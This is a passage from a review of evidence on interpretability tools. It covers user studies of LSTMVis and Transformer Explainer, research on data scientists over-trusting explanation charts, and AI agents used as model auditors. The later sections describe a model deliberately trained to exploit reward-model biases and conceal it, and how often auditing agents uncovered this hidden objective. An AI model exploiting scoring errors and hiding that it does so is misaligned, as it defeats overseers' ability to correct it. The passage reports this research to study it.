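The logs don't cover people who downloaded LSTMVis and ran it on their own models, and these people are the most likely to have used it for research. About 400 programmers had starred the project on GitHub by then, and more than 95 had copied the code to modify it. Other groups had used it to study a model of business processes and vague wording in privacy policies. Serious use of LSTMVis was therefore lower than the visitor count suggests and probably higher than the demo count suggests.

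Transformer Explainer has had more than 490,000 users. Cho and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether it improved users' understanding of transformers.

### What beginners learned

An early test with 145 people compared Transformer Explainer with a blog post, and 74% preferred the tool. Some participants found it hard to know where to start, so the team added a step-by-step guide. It then recruited beginners online and randomly assigned each to the tool, a well-known blog post on GPT-2 or a popular video series. The team removed irrelevant material from the blog post and the videos. Participants could study for up to 45 minutes and then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz without their materials.

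The final sample was 90 people, balanced across the three groups. Those who used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven, and did significantly better than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for both comparisons). They beat the blog group on output probabilities and the video group on the overall architecture. Their lead on attention fell just short of significance. They did relatively poorly on the feed-forward network, the only topic for which the tool has no interactive display of its own.

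This is better evidence than most interpretability tools have, but it has limits. The researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, for reasons such as failing simple questions about the material or studying it for five minutes or less. Anyone who gave up on a confusing tool would have been left out of that tool's average score, so the result applies to people who persist. Two of the three instructors who helped set the learning objectives and review the quiz also co-wrote the paper. The quiz came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't measure what people remembered later.

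The video group scored lower on the quiz than the tool group but rated their own understanding about as highly, so ratings alone would not have shown the difference. One participant gave a rating of 4 out of 5 and then admitted, "I didn't really remember the details".

### Ratings and interviews with experts

Most studies of the research tools rely on ratings or interviews. The evidence on attention viewers is mostly developers' own examples and expert opinions. The AttentionViz team interviewed experts but did not measure whether the display helped them answer questions about a model more accurately. The study of ConceptViz, a feature browser, has ratings from 12 students but no task results.

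Two studies come closer to measuring performance. RNNVis's developers asked four experts to pick the better of two models, and DECODE's developers checked three researchers' categories against a reference set.

Small samples are hard to avoid because few people know enough about sparse autoencoders to take part. Interviews can improve a design, as they did for LSTMVis, but an expert who finds a display convincing may still misread it.

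### When a chart inspires too much trust

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists notice problems that a display reveals. Their models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and were not language models.

Participants used one of two common tools. One displays generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each input, so a person can plot and read each one. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for each of a more complex model's predictions among the inputs.

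Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about everyday problems in their work, then built six such problems into an exercise for 11 others. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless programmer might fill in missing values. The charts then showed a spike in income at 38. Only four of the 11 expressed any suspicion. One of the others commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

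On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted. Most recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, and that 20 misclassified examples are too few to show how to improve a model. They did much worse on the four faults planted in the data, which they noticed in only 11 of 44 possible cases. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

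Several trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One reasoned that such a tool "must be doing something right".

A survey of 197 data scientists then tested how much the content of the charts mattered. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to express suspicion about the data or the tool, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, about two thirds considered it ready. GAM users read their charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users.

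Survey participants had no customers and could not explore the data themselves, which may have made them less careful. Still, there is reason to expect similar mistakes with language-model displays. Anyone who looked for the spike at age 38 could see it, whereas a heatmap does not show that a large attention weight is misleading because it multiplies a tiny value vector.

Few participants in Kaur and colleagues' study could accurately describe what the charts showed, even though all of them had been given a tutorial. In a later study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), ten practitioners used a different tool. Most answered questions with it successfully but struggled with background concepts such as prior class probabilities, and the paper recommends including a well-designed tutorial in every tool. Where the tutorial appears may also matter. Transformer Explainer's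 guide is inside the display and highlights the parts it describes, and participants rated it the tool's most useful feature.

### AI agents as users

Some of the newest users of these tools are language models. An auditing agent chooses its own tools, questions another model and writes a report. Because it works mainly with text, it needs different output than a person looking at charts does. Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw readings from sparse autoencoders and activation oracles were too long and noisy for their agent, and had to filter them in several steps to make them usable.

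Agents are convenient for testing tools because they can investigate the same model repeatedly without remembering the answer, which a human team can't do. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

These tests revealed a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces relevant evidence but the agent doesn't benefit. One cause is that agents underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent could supply the first words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

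Agents can also rely on a tool too much, as the data scientists did. In one version of the test, the agent received summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had held with the model. It detected a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it detected a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, down from 60. The agent also questioned the model only about a third as often when it had the summaries.

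The agent's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is small by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. A ranking of tools by how much they help agents could therefore soon be outdated, and it may not hold for people.

### Agents with natural language autoencoders

In the auditing test from the previous section, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent that had to discover that a model knew its odd habits exploited scoring errors. That model had been trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it did so.

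Anthropic gives the success rates for agents that could not search the training data:

| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| With a natural language autoencoder | 12–15% |
| Without one, even with other interpretability tools | under 3% |

In a typical successful run, the agent prompted the model to show one of its habits, then read explanations of the activations throughout the reply. Some explanations described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on the invented documents, though the autoencoder's own training did not include them.

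This is a clear improvement over the baseline, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. If each run independently had a 12% chance of success, 20 runs would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one correct report. Someone would then have to pick out the two or three correct reports from the wrong ones. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed specific habits but not the scoring errors behind them, and an investigator facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the right layer in advance.

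People have done better at a similar task. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the hidden objective in an earlier game with a model of this kind. The conditions were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

In a November 2026 review of the field, however, Barez and colleagues conclude that tools for inspecting a model's internals, such as activation oracles, have not given agents clear gains. They note that agents can also work from a model's behaviour alone.

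*Pando* (2026) presents a test designed so that a model's behaviour alone is not enough to reveal how it makes decisions. Researchers train a model to answer yes or no about records with ten fields, following a hidden rule. For example, the rule might check an applicant's income first and look at savings only if the income is low. An agent sees the model's answers to some records, with or without readings from an interpretability tool, and predicts its answers to new ones. The results were also negative, in a setting the benchmark's designers consider easier than a real audit. But a rule for sorting records is quite unlike a hidden motive, so a tool that fails this test might still help to uncover a motive.

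In all these tests, researchers planted the behaviour in the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures a tool by how much better an agent predicts a model's behaviour with the tool than the same kind of agent does without it. It warns that results on planted behaviours can vary considerably with how researchers trained the model, and that a tool's advantage may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.
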